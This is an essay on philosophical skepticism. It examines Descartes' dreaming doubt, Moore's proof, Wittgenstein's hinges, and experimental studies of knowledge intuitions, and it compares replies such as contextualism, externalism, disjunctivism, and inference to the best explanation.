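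In *1% Skepticism*, Eric Schwitzgebel says he is about 99 percent confident that he is awake and not massively deluded, and he gives the remaining one percent to all the radically skeptical possibilities together. He is therefore not certain that he is awake. It is harder to say whether he knows it, since the lottery ticket example suggests that a high probability may not be enough for knowledge. A skeptic might use this to argue, without relying on infallibilism, that Schwitzgebel doesn't know he is awake. But the skeptic would have to show that the skeptical possibilities deserve as much as one percent, and merely describing them doesn't show that.

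Separating the two conclusions does not answer Hume, whose argument does not depend on infallibilism.

### Descartes' two standards

In his replies to the second set of objections, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Descartes says that someone who has perfect certainty has everything he could reasonably want. But he knew that people manage without it. In the *Principles of Philosophy* he calls a belief morally certain if it is certain enough for the conduct of life, even though it could be false. For example, people who have never been to Rome do not doubt that it is a city in Italy, although everyone who told them so might have been deceiving them. Or suppose a man receives a letter in cipher and gets sensible Latin by replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet. He will be sure he has read it correctly, though the writer could have meant something else.

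Descartes applies this distinction to dreaming in the *Discourse on the Method*. He says we are morally certain that we have bodies and that there are stars and an earth, and that it seems extravagant to doubt this. Dreams give us grounds for doubt only when we ask for metaphysical certainty. On his account, then, the dreaming argument leaves the meditator morally certain that he is sitting by the fire. Moral certainty is at least as strong as what we usually require for knowledge. For example, we say that a man knows where he left his umbrella on weaker grounds than most people have for believing that Rome exists.

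Nobody applies the higher standard in everyday life, but Stroud warned against concluding from this that the standard has nothing to do with knowledge. As Echeverri explains the point, it can be unreasonable to make a demand even though the principle behind it is true, just as it can be rude to make a true remark. The reason we don't ask a witness to prove that she was awake may simply be that the court has other things to do. Stroud is right that our habits don't settle the matter. But someone who thinks that knowledge requires metaphysical certainty needs some evidence for this, and the most obvious place to look is the way people use the word "know".

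### Unger on knowledge and certainty

Peter Unger did look there. He observed in *Ignorance* (1975) that it sounds inconsistent to say "She knows that it's raining, but she isn't certain of it". Besides comparing "know" with "flat" and "empty", he argued from what it is like to be certain:

1. If someone knows something, it is all right for her to be absolutely certain of it.
2. To be absolutely certain of something is to be unwilling to let any new experience count against it.
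3. It is never all right to have that attitude.
4. So nobody knows anything.

Unger's argument does not involve dreams or demons, and it applies to arithmetic as readily as to the paper in the meditator's hand. Its use of the best case is also unusual, because the surer we are of something, the more closed our minds are to evidence against it, and so the more dogmatic we seem.

The second step is doubtful. I am certain of my own name, but if I woke in a hospital and several doctors told me it was something else, I would listen to them. My certainty today does not commit me to ignoring them then. The link between knowledge and feeling certain is also looser than Unger's sentence about the rain suggests. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described a man who thinks he has never learned any English history, but who gets several dates right in a quiz because he once learned them. He believes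 he is guessing, yet many people would say he knew the dates.

Dretske answered the comparison with "flat" by pointing out that a road is flat if it has no bumps, and that irregularities visible only under a microscope don't count as bumps. A warehouse can be empty even though it is full of air, because air is not the kind of thing people store in warehouses. Knowledge may likewise require us to exclude every relevant doubt, but not every possible doubt. Unger later came to think, in *Philosophical Relativity* (1984), that nothing settles whether we should understand such words strictly or loosely.

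### Moore's pencil

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore thought that the skeptic's choice of example could be turned against him. In *Four Forms of Scepticism* he discusses Russell's view that he does not know for certain that he is holding a pencil, or that the person he is talking to is conscious. Moore finds four assumptions behind it:

1. He does not know these things immediately.
2. They do not follow logically from anything that he does know immediately.
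3. If so, his belief in them must rest on an analogical or inductive argument.
4. Nothing that rests on such an argument is certain knowledge.

Moore accepts the first three but rejects the fourth, because he is more certain that he knows this is a pencil than he is of any of the four, and he thinks it would be irrational to rank them the other way. He treats dreaming similarly in his lecture *Certainty*. He concedes that if he does not know he is awake, he does not know he is standing up, but he can equally reason that he knows he is standing up and therefore knows he is awake. His most famous example is his own hand, which he held up to prove that there is an external world.

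The best-case strategy makes Moore's reply possible. Because a skeptic attacks the claims we are surest of, his premises are likely to be less certain than those claims. Moore could not have replied this way to an attack on a less certain belief, such as one about a distant tower.

Descartes would not have accepted the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Moore a particularist, someone who trusts our judgments about particular examples of knowledge and uses them to test general principles, and Descartes a methodist, who starts from the principles and tests the examples against them. Descartes distrusted what seems obvious because it had once seemed obvious that the earth does not move. This is a fair warning, but astronomers overturned that belief with observations and calculations. The skeptic has only principles about knowledge, which have little support beyond seeming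 obvious.

Gonnerman and Waterman, in *Navigating Skepticism*, think that Moore achieves at best a stalemate, because he does not explain why the skeptic's position attracts us if our knowledge is beyond question. An argument can be bad even if nobody has explained its appeal, but someone who feels that appeal will want an explanation.

### Wittgenstein on what we do not doubt

Wittgenstein spent much of his last year and a half writing about Moore's examples, in notes that his editors published in 1969 as *On Certainty*. He agreed that no evidence Moore could offer for having two hands was more certain than the fact itself. But he concluded that Moore was wrong to say he *knew* he had them. When people say they know something, they can usually say how they know, or what they would do to make sure. If I doubted that I had hands, I would have no reason to trust my eyes when I looked for them,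 and I could just as well look for my hands to test my eyes.

Wittgenstein thought that some claims have to stay fixed while we investigate others, like the hinges on which a door turns. Nobody can sensibly doubt these claims in ordinary circumstances, but nobody has grounds for them either, so they do not count as knowledge. He applied this to dreaming in his last note, written two days before he died, saying that he could not seriously suppose he was dreaming at that moment.

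If Wittgenstein is right, the best-case strategy fails at the start. Descartes treats his belief that he is holding a piece of paper as the best example of knowledge from the senses, but Wittgenstein would not count it as knowledge at all. Admitting that the meditator does not know he is holding paper would then give us no reason to think that a birdwatcher does not know she is looking at a goldfinch.

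The difficulty is that the same claim can be a hinge for one person and a discovery for another. A man who wakes up after a bad accident may look under the bandages to check whether he still has both hands, and if he sees them, he surely knows that he does. It would be odd if his uninjured visitor did not also know that he has both of his own. Perhaps it sounds odd for the visitor to *say* that he knows it only because it is too obvious to mention.

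### Where people start to deny knowledge

Psychologists and philosophers have also tried to find out why skeptical arguments attract people who do not accept their conclusions. Turri (2015), in *Skeptical appeal*, suspected that skeptics succeed by changing the subject from something we can see to be so to something we must infer is *not* so. He recruited 607 people online and gave each one of eight short stories. In half of the stories, an office worker named Maxwell has parked in space C8, and his assistant remarks that cars do get stolen. Maxwell either looks out of the window or just thinks for a moment, then says either that his car is in C8 or that nobody has stolen it. The other stories concern a woman's belief about a jaguar at the zoo. Turri asked whether the character knew the conclusion or only believed it. The table gives the percentage who answered that the character only believed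 it.

| Basis of the belief | Belief that something is so | Belief that something is not so |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | 20.9% | 27.3% |
| Inference | 42.6% | 71% |

A majority denied knowledge only when the character inferred that something was not so. "I am not dreaming" and "those are not painted mules" seem to be conclusions of this kind. But "I am holding a piece of paper" is a belief that something is so, which the meditator bases on looking. So the skeptic begins with a claim that people readily count as knowledge and shifts their attention to one they don't.

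In a second experiment, with 305 people, the woman stayed at home with a sprained ankle and inferred what was in the enclosure from thousands of earlier visits. When the animal had always been a jaguar, 53 percent denied that she knew it was a jaguar today, and 66.7 percent denied that she knew it was not a leopard. When it had never been a jaguar, 71.8 percent denied that she knew it was not one today. This last belief does not answer any skeptical scenario, yet people were no more willing to call it knowledge than the belief about the leopard. Turri concludes that skeptics exploit a bias against inferred beliefs about what is not the case, and that their scenarios need not be especially hard to rule out.

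People may have good reason to prefer looking to inference, since Maxwell learns more from the window than from his memory. Their preference for positive beliefs is harder to defend. No jaguar is a leopard, so "it's not a leopard" must be at least as probable as "it's a jaguar". However, the difference between those two answers in the second experiment was modest and reached significance on a one-tailed test (*p* = .033). Turri's explanation also does not fit Hume's argument very well, because "the sun will rise tomorrow" is a positive belief. Strikingly, though, about half of his participants denied that an unbroken record of thousands of jaguars gave the woman knowledge of the next one.

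### Whether everyone feels the pull

Stroud wrote that skepticism "appeals to something deep in our nature". Nichols, Stich and Weinberg (2001), in *Metaskepticism*, argued that it appeals mostly to educated Westerners who have studied philosophy. They asked adults in downtown New Brunswick, New Jersey, whether a father at the zoo knew or only believed that an animal was a zebra, given that he could not have told it from a disguised mule at that distance. Most said that he only believed it, but people with less education were more likely to say that he knew (*p* = .038). Among Rutgers students surveyed, those with family origins on the Indian subcontinent were more likely than Westerners to say that a zoo visitor knew (*p* = .049).

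They also described a student who points to his legs to show that he is not a brain living in a simulation. The 48 students who had taken at most two philosophy courses were more likely than the 15 who had taken more to say that he knew this (*p* = .016). The authors inferred that we should not trust skeptical intuitions, because people's backgrounds partly determine whether they have them.

This is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Fifteen students is a very small sample, and students who are drawn to skepticism may be more likely to take philosophy courses. Nichols, Stich and Weinberg acknowledge that their zoo questions asked whether the visitor knew that the animal was a zebra, not whether he knew that it was not a painted mule.

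Attempts to repeat the group's wider findings have mostly failed. Seyedsayamdost's *On Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2015) found no significant differences between ethnic or socioeconomic groups in four sets of data, two collected online and two in person. FORRT's replication record, *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, lists another failure, by Kim and Yuan, for a story about a woman who has replaced her stolen Buick with a Pontiac. The difference between Indians and Westerners in the zebra case has held up better. In a later survey with much larger groups, 55.9 percent of 204 Indians said that the visitor knew, compared with 41.7 percent of 211 Americans. But both groups were divided nearly in half, so nationality is a weak predictor of how a particular person will answer.

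Waterman, Gonnerman and Yan (2017), in *Knowledge, certainty, and skepticism*, found that mentioning a possible error makes people less willing to say that someone knows something, and that the strength of this effect varies between cultures. In a story about a jaguar enclosure where workers might have switched the signs, the effect was more than twice as large for Americans as for Indians. Researchers still disagree about how much philosophical intuitions differ across groups. Knobe argues that they are surprisingly similar, even in studies that report significant differences. Machery and Stich, in a reply on Daily Nous, count 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants in total, that report such differences.

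Jones, in a review of *The Skeptics*, argues that even if everyone shared the skeptic's idea of knowledge, the skeptic would still have to explain why the state he says we cannot attain is worth having. This is hard to explain if he has shown only that we lack metaphysical certainty, because moral certainty is enough to live by.

### Pinillos on a mental shortcut

Ángel Pinillos proposed a more detailed explanation in *Why We Doubt* (2023). Suppose that a test strip always turns blue in unsafe water. A blue strip then cannot make it more likely that the water is safe, and a hiker who didn't know that it was safe before the test doesn't know it afterwards. Pinillos thinks that people use a mental shortcut to detect worthless evidence of this kind. They check whether a person would still have their main reason for a belief if the belief were false. Nozick's sensitivity condition is similar,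 but concerns whether the person would still have the belief itself. My main reason for thinking that I am not a brain in a vat is that I seem to have hands. I would still seem to have hands if I were a brain in a vat, so I feel that I don't know that I'm not one.

The shortcut leaves out how confident the person was beforehand. If the hiker already knew from a reliable map that the water was safe, she still knows it after using the useless strip. Likewise, Pinillos argues, I was already very confident yesterday that I had hands, and therefore that I was not a handless brain. The rule about worthless evidence does not imply that I am ignorant, although the shortcut makes me feel that I am. Gonnerman and Waterman give the example of a gutter installer who judges a drop by eye to be 20 feet and then measures it at 21. He should give up his estimate, and Pinillos thinks we should similarly give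 up the belief that we don't know we are not in a vat.

Gonnerman and Waterman doubt that this will help many people. Somebody whose main reason is "I have hands", rather than "I seem to have hands", would not have that reason in the vat, so the shortcut would never have made her doubt. The argument therefore works best for the people who were least likely to doubt in the first place. They add that the first experiments on mentioning possible errors found no effect, and that in later ones people often still attributed knowledge, but with less confidence. They want a theory that predicts when people will deny knowledge outright, and think this will take much more data.

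A skeptic can also ask what justified my being so confident yesterday. Pinillos mainly addresses readers who are undecided, and they may accept that the confidence was justified. Descartes' meditator would not, because he is asking whether he should have been confident in his earlier beliefs.

None of these experiments explains why people who deny that they know something usually go on believing it. Jones says that even in a seminar on skepticism he still wholeheartedly believes that he is in the seminar room. He reports the philosopher Michael Ayers's explanation that global scenarios put so much in doubt at once that we have nothing left to judge their likelihood by. Jones suggests that a challenge we cannot assess has no effect on what we believe. If so, people should find painted mules more unsettling than demons, because they can still use what they know about zoos to judge how likely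 the fraud is.

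## Which replies work against which arguments

Philosophers have mostly designed their general replies to skepticism for scenarios involving evil demons or brains in vats. Smith complains that these replies fit badly when the doubt concerns a single zoo pen, and several of them also fail to answer doubts about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Besides rejecting closure, philosophers have seven main replies. None of them gives the meditator *scientia*, so a fairer test is whether they protect everyday knowledge.

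### Moore's proof

In a lecture of 1939, G. E. Moore offered to prove that there are things outside our minds. He held up his hands one after the other and said, "Here is one hand" and "here is another". In the passage that 1000-Word Philosophy's *G. E. Moore’s Proof of an External World* (2021) quotes, he adds that he could do the same in numbers of other ways. The proof has two premises:

1. Here are two hands.
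2. If there are two hands here, there is an external world.
3. So there is an external world.

Ranalli and Walker (2025) point out in *Metaphysical ecumenicalism and Moore's proof* that Moore spent about 70 percent of the lecture on step 2. He thought an external thing must do more than appear in space. If I stare at a chair and look away, I may see an after-image in front of me that nobody else could see. Other people can see the chair, and its existence does not entail that anyone has ever had an experience. Ranalli and Walker doubt that hands must be external in this sense. Berkeley talked about touching things with his hands while denying that matter exists, and Mark Zuckerberg has talked about his avatar's hands. If hands can be immaterial or virtual, then step 1 could be true in a world without material objects, and step 2 is false.

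Most critics instead object that Moore's proof is useless to anyone who doubts its conclusion. Wright (2025), in *So, Was Moore Basically Right?*, gives the example of a woman who reads 10:51 on a town clock and infers that it is 10:51. She then concludes that the clock must be right, since it shows the correct time. Her conclusion follows, but she has learned nothing about the clock, because its reading is evidence of the time only if she already has a reason to trust it. Wright thinks an argument can extend our knowledge only if we could accept the evidence for its premises while keeping an open mind about its conclusion. Moore's proof fails this test because his visual experience is evidence of hands only if there is an external world for him to see.

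The same test rules out similar proofs against the other doubts, such as "I am standing up, so I am awake" or "That child is in pain, so she has a mind". It also rules out a zoo visitor's argument that the animals are zebras and therefore not painted mules, unless she relies on what she knows about zoos, in which case she doesn't need the proof.

Wright is answering Adam Leite, who defended a position close to Moore's in a 2024 book. Leite thinks we know that we are not dreaming because we know what dreams are like, and that we are not brains in vats because the technology does not exist. He admits that someone neutral about these possibilities could not use this evidence to reason their way out of neutrality, but he thinks it can still be decisive. For instance, his driving license supports his belief that he lives in Indiana, though he did not infer that belief from the license. Wright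 replies that if we know something, there must be some way for a person who does not know it to come to know it. He compares Leite's appeal to common sense to answering Zeno's paradoxes of motion by insisting that things obviously move.

Wright is right that Moore's proof cannot remove a doubt, but Moore could still have known that he had hands. He can also still say that he is more certain that he has hands than that the skeptic's premises are true. He can give a similar reply to every skeptical argument, but it never shows which premise is false.

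### Contextualism

Contextualists, including Stewart Cohen and Keith DeRose, think that the standards for "know" and "justified" vary with the conversation, as the standard for "tall" does. A teacher can call a ten-year-old tall and a basketball coach can call the same child short without contradicting each other. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, it is true to call a belief justified if its justification exceeds a threshold that depends on what people are discussing. At breakfast the threshold is low, so the meditator's cook can truly say that the meditator knows he is by the fire. When philosophers start to discuss dreams, the threshold rises, and in their conversation it is true to say that he doesn't know it. Closure holds in both conversations, provided nobody changes the threshold halfway through an argument.

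If "know" changes its meaning with context, that would explain why skeptical arguments seem compelling in a seminar and silly in everyday life. But the cause could instead be the mental shortcut that Pinillos proposes again in *Précis of Why We Doubt* (2024), in which case "know" need not change its meaning.

Contextualism works well against the argument that zoo visitors don't know the animals they see are zebras because they could be painted mules. A father who tells his son that he knows they are zebras is right by the standard of a family outing, though he would have to meet a higher standard if a keeper had just mentioned fraud. His knowledge of zoos gives him some justification, so it makes sense to ask whether he has enough.

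Contextualists, who hold that the standards for knowledge vary with context, cannot answer Hume's argument just by appealing to lower standards. Hume concludes that past sunrises give us no reason at all to expect another, and someone with no justification fails even the lowest standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same difficulty arises for skepticism about the external world, because the skeptic denies that we are even slightly justified in rejecting his scenario. A contextualist therefore needs a separate argument that we have some justification. Descartes' own version is easier for her to answer, because the meditator admits that his old opinions are highly probable. But a skeptic can reply that he was only ever interested in the demanding kind of knowledge.

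On a related view, the standard for knowledge depends on what is at stake for the believer, not on the conversation. A faint memory of orange juice in the fridge may be enough for someone mildly thirsty, but not for a diabetic who urgently needs sugar. The meditator has shut himself away where nothing practical depends on his opinions, so on this view it should be unusually easy for him to know that he is by the fire.

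### Externalism

Externalists think that facts a person is unaware of can make her belief count as knowledge. If her eyesight is reliable, she can learn that it is snowing by looking out of the window, even if she has never wondered whether it is reliable. Similarly, the meditator may know that there is a fire without first establishing that he is awake. This contradicts step 4 of Stroud's version of the argument from dreaming.

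Ernest Sosa proposed that knowledge requires safety. A belief is safe if the person would not easily have held it on the same basis without its being true. Safety differs from Nozick's sensitivity condition, although it sounds like the same condition turned around. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, we toss a coin to decide which of us will strike a match. You win, you strike it and it lights. If I had struck it, it would have lit. But it doesn't follow that if it had not lit, I would not have struck it, because it might have been wet. Similarly, my belief that I am not in a vat is not sensitive, but it is safe as long as I could not easily have ended up in one. Sosa thinks we deny that we know we are not in vats because we confuse the two conditions.

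Safety may be too strict a condition on knowledge. Suppose Judy is directing guests to a Halloween party down the road on the left. The host wants to avoid Michael, so if Michael turns up, Judy is to call the host, who will move the party to another house. A guest who nearly came disguised as Michael gets the right directions. He seems to know where the party is, although he could easily have believed the same thing on the same basis and been wrong.

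Safety gives reassuring results for most of the doubts. My belief that my neighbor has a mind is safe if there are no zombies around, and my prediction of a sunrise is safe if nature is as regular as it seems. A visitor to an honest zoo can know that she is looking at zebras, even if she has no evidence against Smith's exceptional zoo, because few zoos would deceive their visitors. Dreaming is harder to deal with than the vat, because a man in a dressing gown by a warm fire could easily have dozed off. If he would then have believed on the same basis that he was awake, his present belief is not safe. Sosa can answer that sleepers only imagine believing they are awake. An externalist who thinks they really believe it has to show that the sleeper's basis differs from the waking man's.

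The externalist says that if my senses are reliable, I know a great deal. Wright therefore presents a new paradox against our right to *claim* knowledge. When I look at my watch and say that I know the time, I commit myself to accepting that the watch has not stopped, that nobody has reset it, that I have not crossed into another time zone and that my eyes are working. I also commit myself to accepting that there is an external world that people can perceive. I cannot support this last commitment with anything I have perceived, because I must already accept it before I can claim to have learned anything by looking.

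An externalist can reply that people know many things they are in no position to claim to know. That is true, so the skeptic has not shown that the meditator is ignorant. But the meditator wanted to examine his own opinions, and it does not help him much to hear that he may well know there is a fire if he is awake.

### Disjunctivism

John McDowell and Duncan Pritchard think the meditator can have a better reason than this. If he is awake and all is well, his reason for believing in the fire is that he *sees* that there is one, and nobody can see that there is a fire unless there is. If he were dreaming, he would only seem to see it, which is a much worse reason. Philosophers call this view disjunctivism because it says that someone who seems to see a fire is in one of two different positions. In Pritchard's version, as Smith explains it, someone who has the better reason can also recognize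 by reflection that he has it. Pritchard notes that in everyday life "I can see it" is a good answer to "How do you know?"

If disjunctivism is true, the meditator's evidence favors there being a fire over his dreaming one, whether he doubts this one experience or all of them. Disjunctivism extends less easily to other minds, because people disagree about whether anyone literally sees that another person is in pain. In the mule case, the reply requires that an untrained visitor can see that an animal is a zebra even though she couldn't tell it from a well-disguised mule.

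Nobody can see that the sun will rise tomorrow, so it is hard to say what would count as a good reason for predicting it. "I know that it will rise" does guarantee a sunrise, but Hume was asking how anyone knows this. Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence consists of everything she knows. If so, my evidence may include the fact that the sun will rise tomorrow, but only after I have come to know it from something else.

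A disjunctivist could also appeal to processes we see going on, but seeing a process guarantees only what is happening now. If a glass has slipped off the table, I can see that it is falling, yet somebody may still catch it. Disjunctivism can assure me that I really saw the earlier sunrises and did not just seem to, but Hume never disputed that.

Smith uses his example of the unseen die to argue that we do not need disjunctivism to answer the underdetermination argument. Nobody sees which number the die shows, yet the evidence favors the claim that it shows a number from one to five over the claim that it shows six. So even a disjunctivist has to admit that evidence can favor a claim without guaranteeing it, and anyone who admits this can reject the assumption behind the argument. Disjunctivism may be true for other reasons, but we should not adopt it just to escape that argument.

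Wright's paradox also applies to disjunctivism, and he states it for someone who perceives things directly. I cannot tell by reflection alone whether I am seeing a fire or only seem to be. So before I can claim that I see one, I must accept that conditions are right for seeing, and the skeptic will ask what entitles me to accept that.

### Hinges and entitlement

Wright himself answers that we are entitled to accept some things without evidence. He argued in 2004 that we may accept that we are not in a skeptical scenario because otherwise we would not be justified in believing anything. To accept something, in his sense, is roughly to reason and act as if one believed it. In his 2025 paper he treats this as the real lesson of skepticism, since every inquiry depends on presuppositions that no inquiry has established. He thinks the skeptic notices this dependence and concludes that we lack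 knowledge, but should instead have drawn a conclusion about what knowledge is like.

Pritchard developed Wittgenstein's remarks about hinges in *Epistemic Angst* (2015), arguing that our hinge commitments are not beliefs of the kind we could acquire by inference. Closure, on a common formulation, concerns beliefs that people form by competent deduction, so a skeptic cannot use it to argue that if we don't know a hinge, we don't know that there is a fire. Other readers of Wittgenstein go further and say that hinges do not describe the world. For them, accepting that there are external objects is more like adopting a way of investigating than like accepting that there is milk in the fridge.

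"Other people have minds", "nature is uniform" and "my life is not one long dream" are good candidates for such presuppositions. "I am awake now" is less suitable, because a patient with narcolepsy may seriously wonder whether it is true and look for evidence.

As Smith points out, "Those animals are not painted mules" is not a deep presupposition. A zoo visitor can test it, and nobody would call it part of our form of life or deny that it describes a way the world could be. Smith's skeptic can therefore argue without challenging any deep presupposition.

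Letting people dismiss shallow possibilities too goes wrong when they have a real reason to worry. Vogel (1993), in *Dismissing Skeptical Possibilities*, describes Duke, who seems to see a rabbit hop past. He remembers taking a pill from one of two bottles, one of aspirin and one of LSD, but not which. The LSD would certainly have made him hallucinate. If he may simply trust his eyes, he can infer that there is a rabbit, that he is not hallucinating it and that he must have taken the aspirin, even though he has no evidence about which pill he took.

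Vogel attacks the view that we may reject skeptical hypotheses merely because they are skeptical, which is cruder than Wright's view. But his complaint that calling our preference for the everyday view legitimate doesn't make it so also applies to Wright's appeal to entitlement. Needing an assumption to get on with my inquiries gives me no reason to think it is true. Reichenbach's defense of induction has the same weakness.

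### Putnam on what a brain in a vat could mean

In 1981 Hilary Putnam argued that a person cannot truly think that she has always been a brain in a vat. He believed that our words refer to things only if we are connected with those things in the right way, usually through causes. A brain that has spent its whole existence attached to a computer has never had any contact with a tree, so when it thinks "There is a tree", it is not thinking about trees. Nor can it think about vats. We can put the argument in three steps:

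1. If I have always been a brain in a vat, my word "vat" does not refer to vats.
2. My word "vat" refers to vats.
3. So I have not always been a brain in a vat.

A skeptic can question step 2, even though it looks trivial because any English speaker can say that "vat" refers to vats. A lifelong brain in a vat could produce the same sentence, and it would be true in the brain's language, whatever "vat" refers to there. So the skeptic may grant that I can truly say the words and still ask whether I know which language I am speaking.

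Even if the argument works, it has a very narrow range. Suppose scientists put my brain in a vat last night. I learned the word "tree" from trees, and it still refers to them, so I can correctly think that I may be in a vat with no trees nearby. For the same reason, the argument does not answer the Now Dreaming Doubt, because the meditator learned the word "fire" while he was awake. It has some force against the Always Dreaming Doubt, which allows that he may never have come across a fire. But Smith notes that arguments of this kind would at most restore some very general claims, such as that there are external objects, and the meditator wanted to know about the fire in front of him.

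The argument doesn't answer the other doubts, because our words would keep their meanings even if those doubts were correct. Someone who has a mind can use the word "mind" to wonder whether anyone else has one. Past sunrises are enough to give "sunrise" its meaning, even if the sun doesn't rise tomorrow. Visitors to a zoo can think about zebras even if the animals in front of them are painted mules.

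### The world as the best explanation

Bertrand Russell wrote in 1912 that life could be one long dream, but that the existence of physical objects is a simpler explanation of our experience. His example was a cat that he sees in one corner of a room and later in another. If the cat is real, it walked across while he wasn't looking. If it consists only of his experiences, it stopped existing and reappeared somewhere else, and we cannot explain why it came back hungry. Philosophers call this reasoning inference to the best explanation, or abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes it as explanatory reasoning used to justify a hypothesis.

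Vogel thinks that skeptical hypotheses must be worse than common sense by ordinary standards, and not just by a special rule against skepticism. Suppose the evidence slightly favors the view that Jan van Eyck painted the Ghent Altarpiece alone over the view that his brother Hubert helped him. If the hypothesis that I am a brain in a vat looking at a simulated altarpiece were as well supported as the view that Jan worked alone, it would be more reasonable to think that I am in a vat than that Hubert helped, which is absurd.

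In 1990 Vogel tried to explain why the vat hypothesis is worse than the everyday explanation of our experience. A skeptic can design the hypothesis to copy the everyday explanation's structure, so that each object we believe in corresponds to a file on the computer's disk. If I seem to see a hyacinth by my door, there is a hyacinth file with a physical feature, which Vogel calls its pseudo-location, that makes the hyacinth appear to be there. Vogel thought it a necessary truth, needing no explanation, that two physical objects can't be in the same place at once. But two files could have the same pseudo-location. The skeptic must therefore either add a law that they never do, which makes his hypothesis more complicated, or leave unexplained why we never seem to see two things in one place.

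Carter, in *Abduction, Skepticism, and Indirect Realism*, denies Vogel's claim that it is a necessary truth that two objects cannot be in the same place at once. Physicists discovered by experiment that two electrons cannot be in the same state, and some other particles, called bosons, do not obey this rule. So the everyday hypothesis may need an extra law, as the skeptical one does, and would then lose the advantage Vogel claims for it.

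Carter's main objection comes from Sosa, and it threatens any argument of this type. If we describe our evidence purely in terms of how things seem, we may have too little to support a theory of the world, but if we describe it as evidence about objects and where they are, we have already assumed what we wanted to prove. Hasan (2018), in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, tries to avoid this problem by starting from the spatial content of visual experience. Carter doubts that anyone could understand what it is for two objects to overlap just by observing patterns in how things look.

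### Three experiments on whether anything else exists

The most direct answer to Sosa is an example of evidence that is rich enough but does not assume an external world. Schwitzgebel and Alan Moore tried to produce such evidence in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World* (2015) by testing radical solipsism, the view that nothing exists except my own stream of conscious experience. Schwitzgebel, the only subject, allowed himself to rely on introspection, ordinary scientific reasoning and his memory of that day's experiments, but not on his belief that anything had existed the day before.

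In the first experiment he looked at 20 four-digit numbers, guessed in about two seconds each whether they were prime, and then had what seemed to be a spreadsheet identify the primes. When he checked by hand, his calculations matched the spreadsheet's answers 19 times out of 20 but his guesses only 11 times (*p* = .008). With Roman numerals the scores were 19 and 13 (*p* = .044). He later found that the spreadsheet's two apparent errors were mistakes in his own calculations. He argued that if only his conscious experience existed, nothing could have worked out the answers faster than he did.

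For the second experiment, Alan read Schwitzgebel a list of 20 three-digit numbers and a list of 20 three-letter groups. Schwitzgebel recalled seven of the numbers and eight of the groups. Alan then showed him both full lists and explained that the numbers came from the decimal expansion of 1/2012 and the letters were every other letter of a famous passage by Martin Luther King. The items Schwitzgebel remembered fitted these rules, and he put the odds of that happening by luck at about one in a million. He inferred that something had preserved the lists while he forgot them. Finally, he played 20 games of speed chess against Alan and lost 17, with one stalemate.

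A solipsist can insist that his experiences follow one another according to laws and have no cause outside experience. But one of those laws would have to make the word "prime" appear next to prime numbers, in either notation, before he knew which numbers were prime. Schwitzgebel and Moore find this strained, and by the ordinary standards of science it is. To the objection that he might have dreamed the chess, they answer that dreams are vague about the moves, and that if some hidden part of him could invent such good moves, then something exists besides his conscious experience.

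That answer defeats radical solipsism but not Descartes' doubts. The unknown faculty behind the Always Dreaming Doubt could be the kind of hidden part that Schwitzgebel and Moore allow. They also admit that the external world they have found could be an evil demon. The experiments also don't show that anyone else has feelings, since a chess computer could also have beaten Schwitzgebel at chess. *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat* (2024) suggests that doubt about the external world may be two problems, one about knowledge that depends on other minds and one about knowledge that does not. The experiments make progress only on the second.

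Explanatory reasoning works better against narrower doubts. Vogel remarks that if someone seems to see a rabbit in normal conditions, ordinary induction or explanation is enough to dismiss the possibility of a mechanical fake. The painted mules are similar, since even in Smith's enlarged version somebody needs a motive for the fraud. Likewise, being awake explains the meditator's orderly evening better than an unusually tidy dream would. Against Hume, however, we would first have to show that good explanations of the past are a guide to the future.

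The table shows how far each reply would protect everyday knowledge if the reply is otherwise sound. "Partly" means that the reply needs further support, doesn't identify the faulty premise, or works only against some versions of the doubt.

| | Dreaming now | Always dreaming | Other minds | Tomorrow's sunrise | Painted mules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's proof | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
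| Contextualism | Partly | Partly | Partly | Does not apply | Helps |
| Externalism | Partly | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Disjunctivism | Helps | Helps | Partly | Does not apply | Partly |
| Hinges and entitlement | Partly | Helps | Helps | Helps | Does not apply |
| Putnam's argument | Does not apply | Partly | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Best explanation | Helps | Helps | Partly | Partly | Helps |
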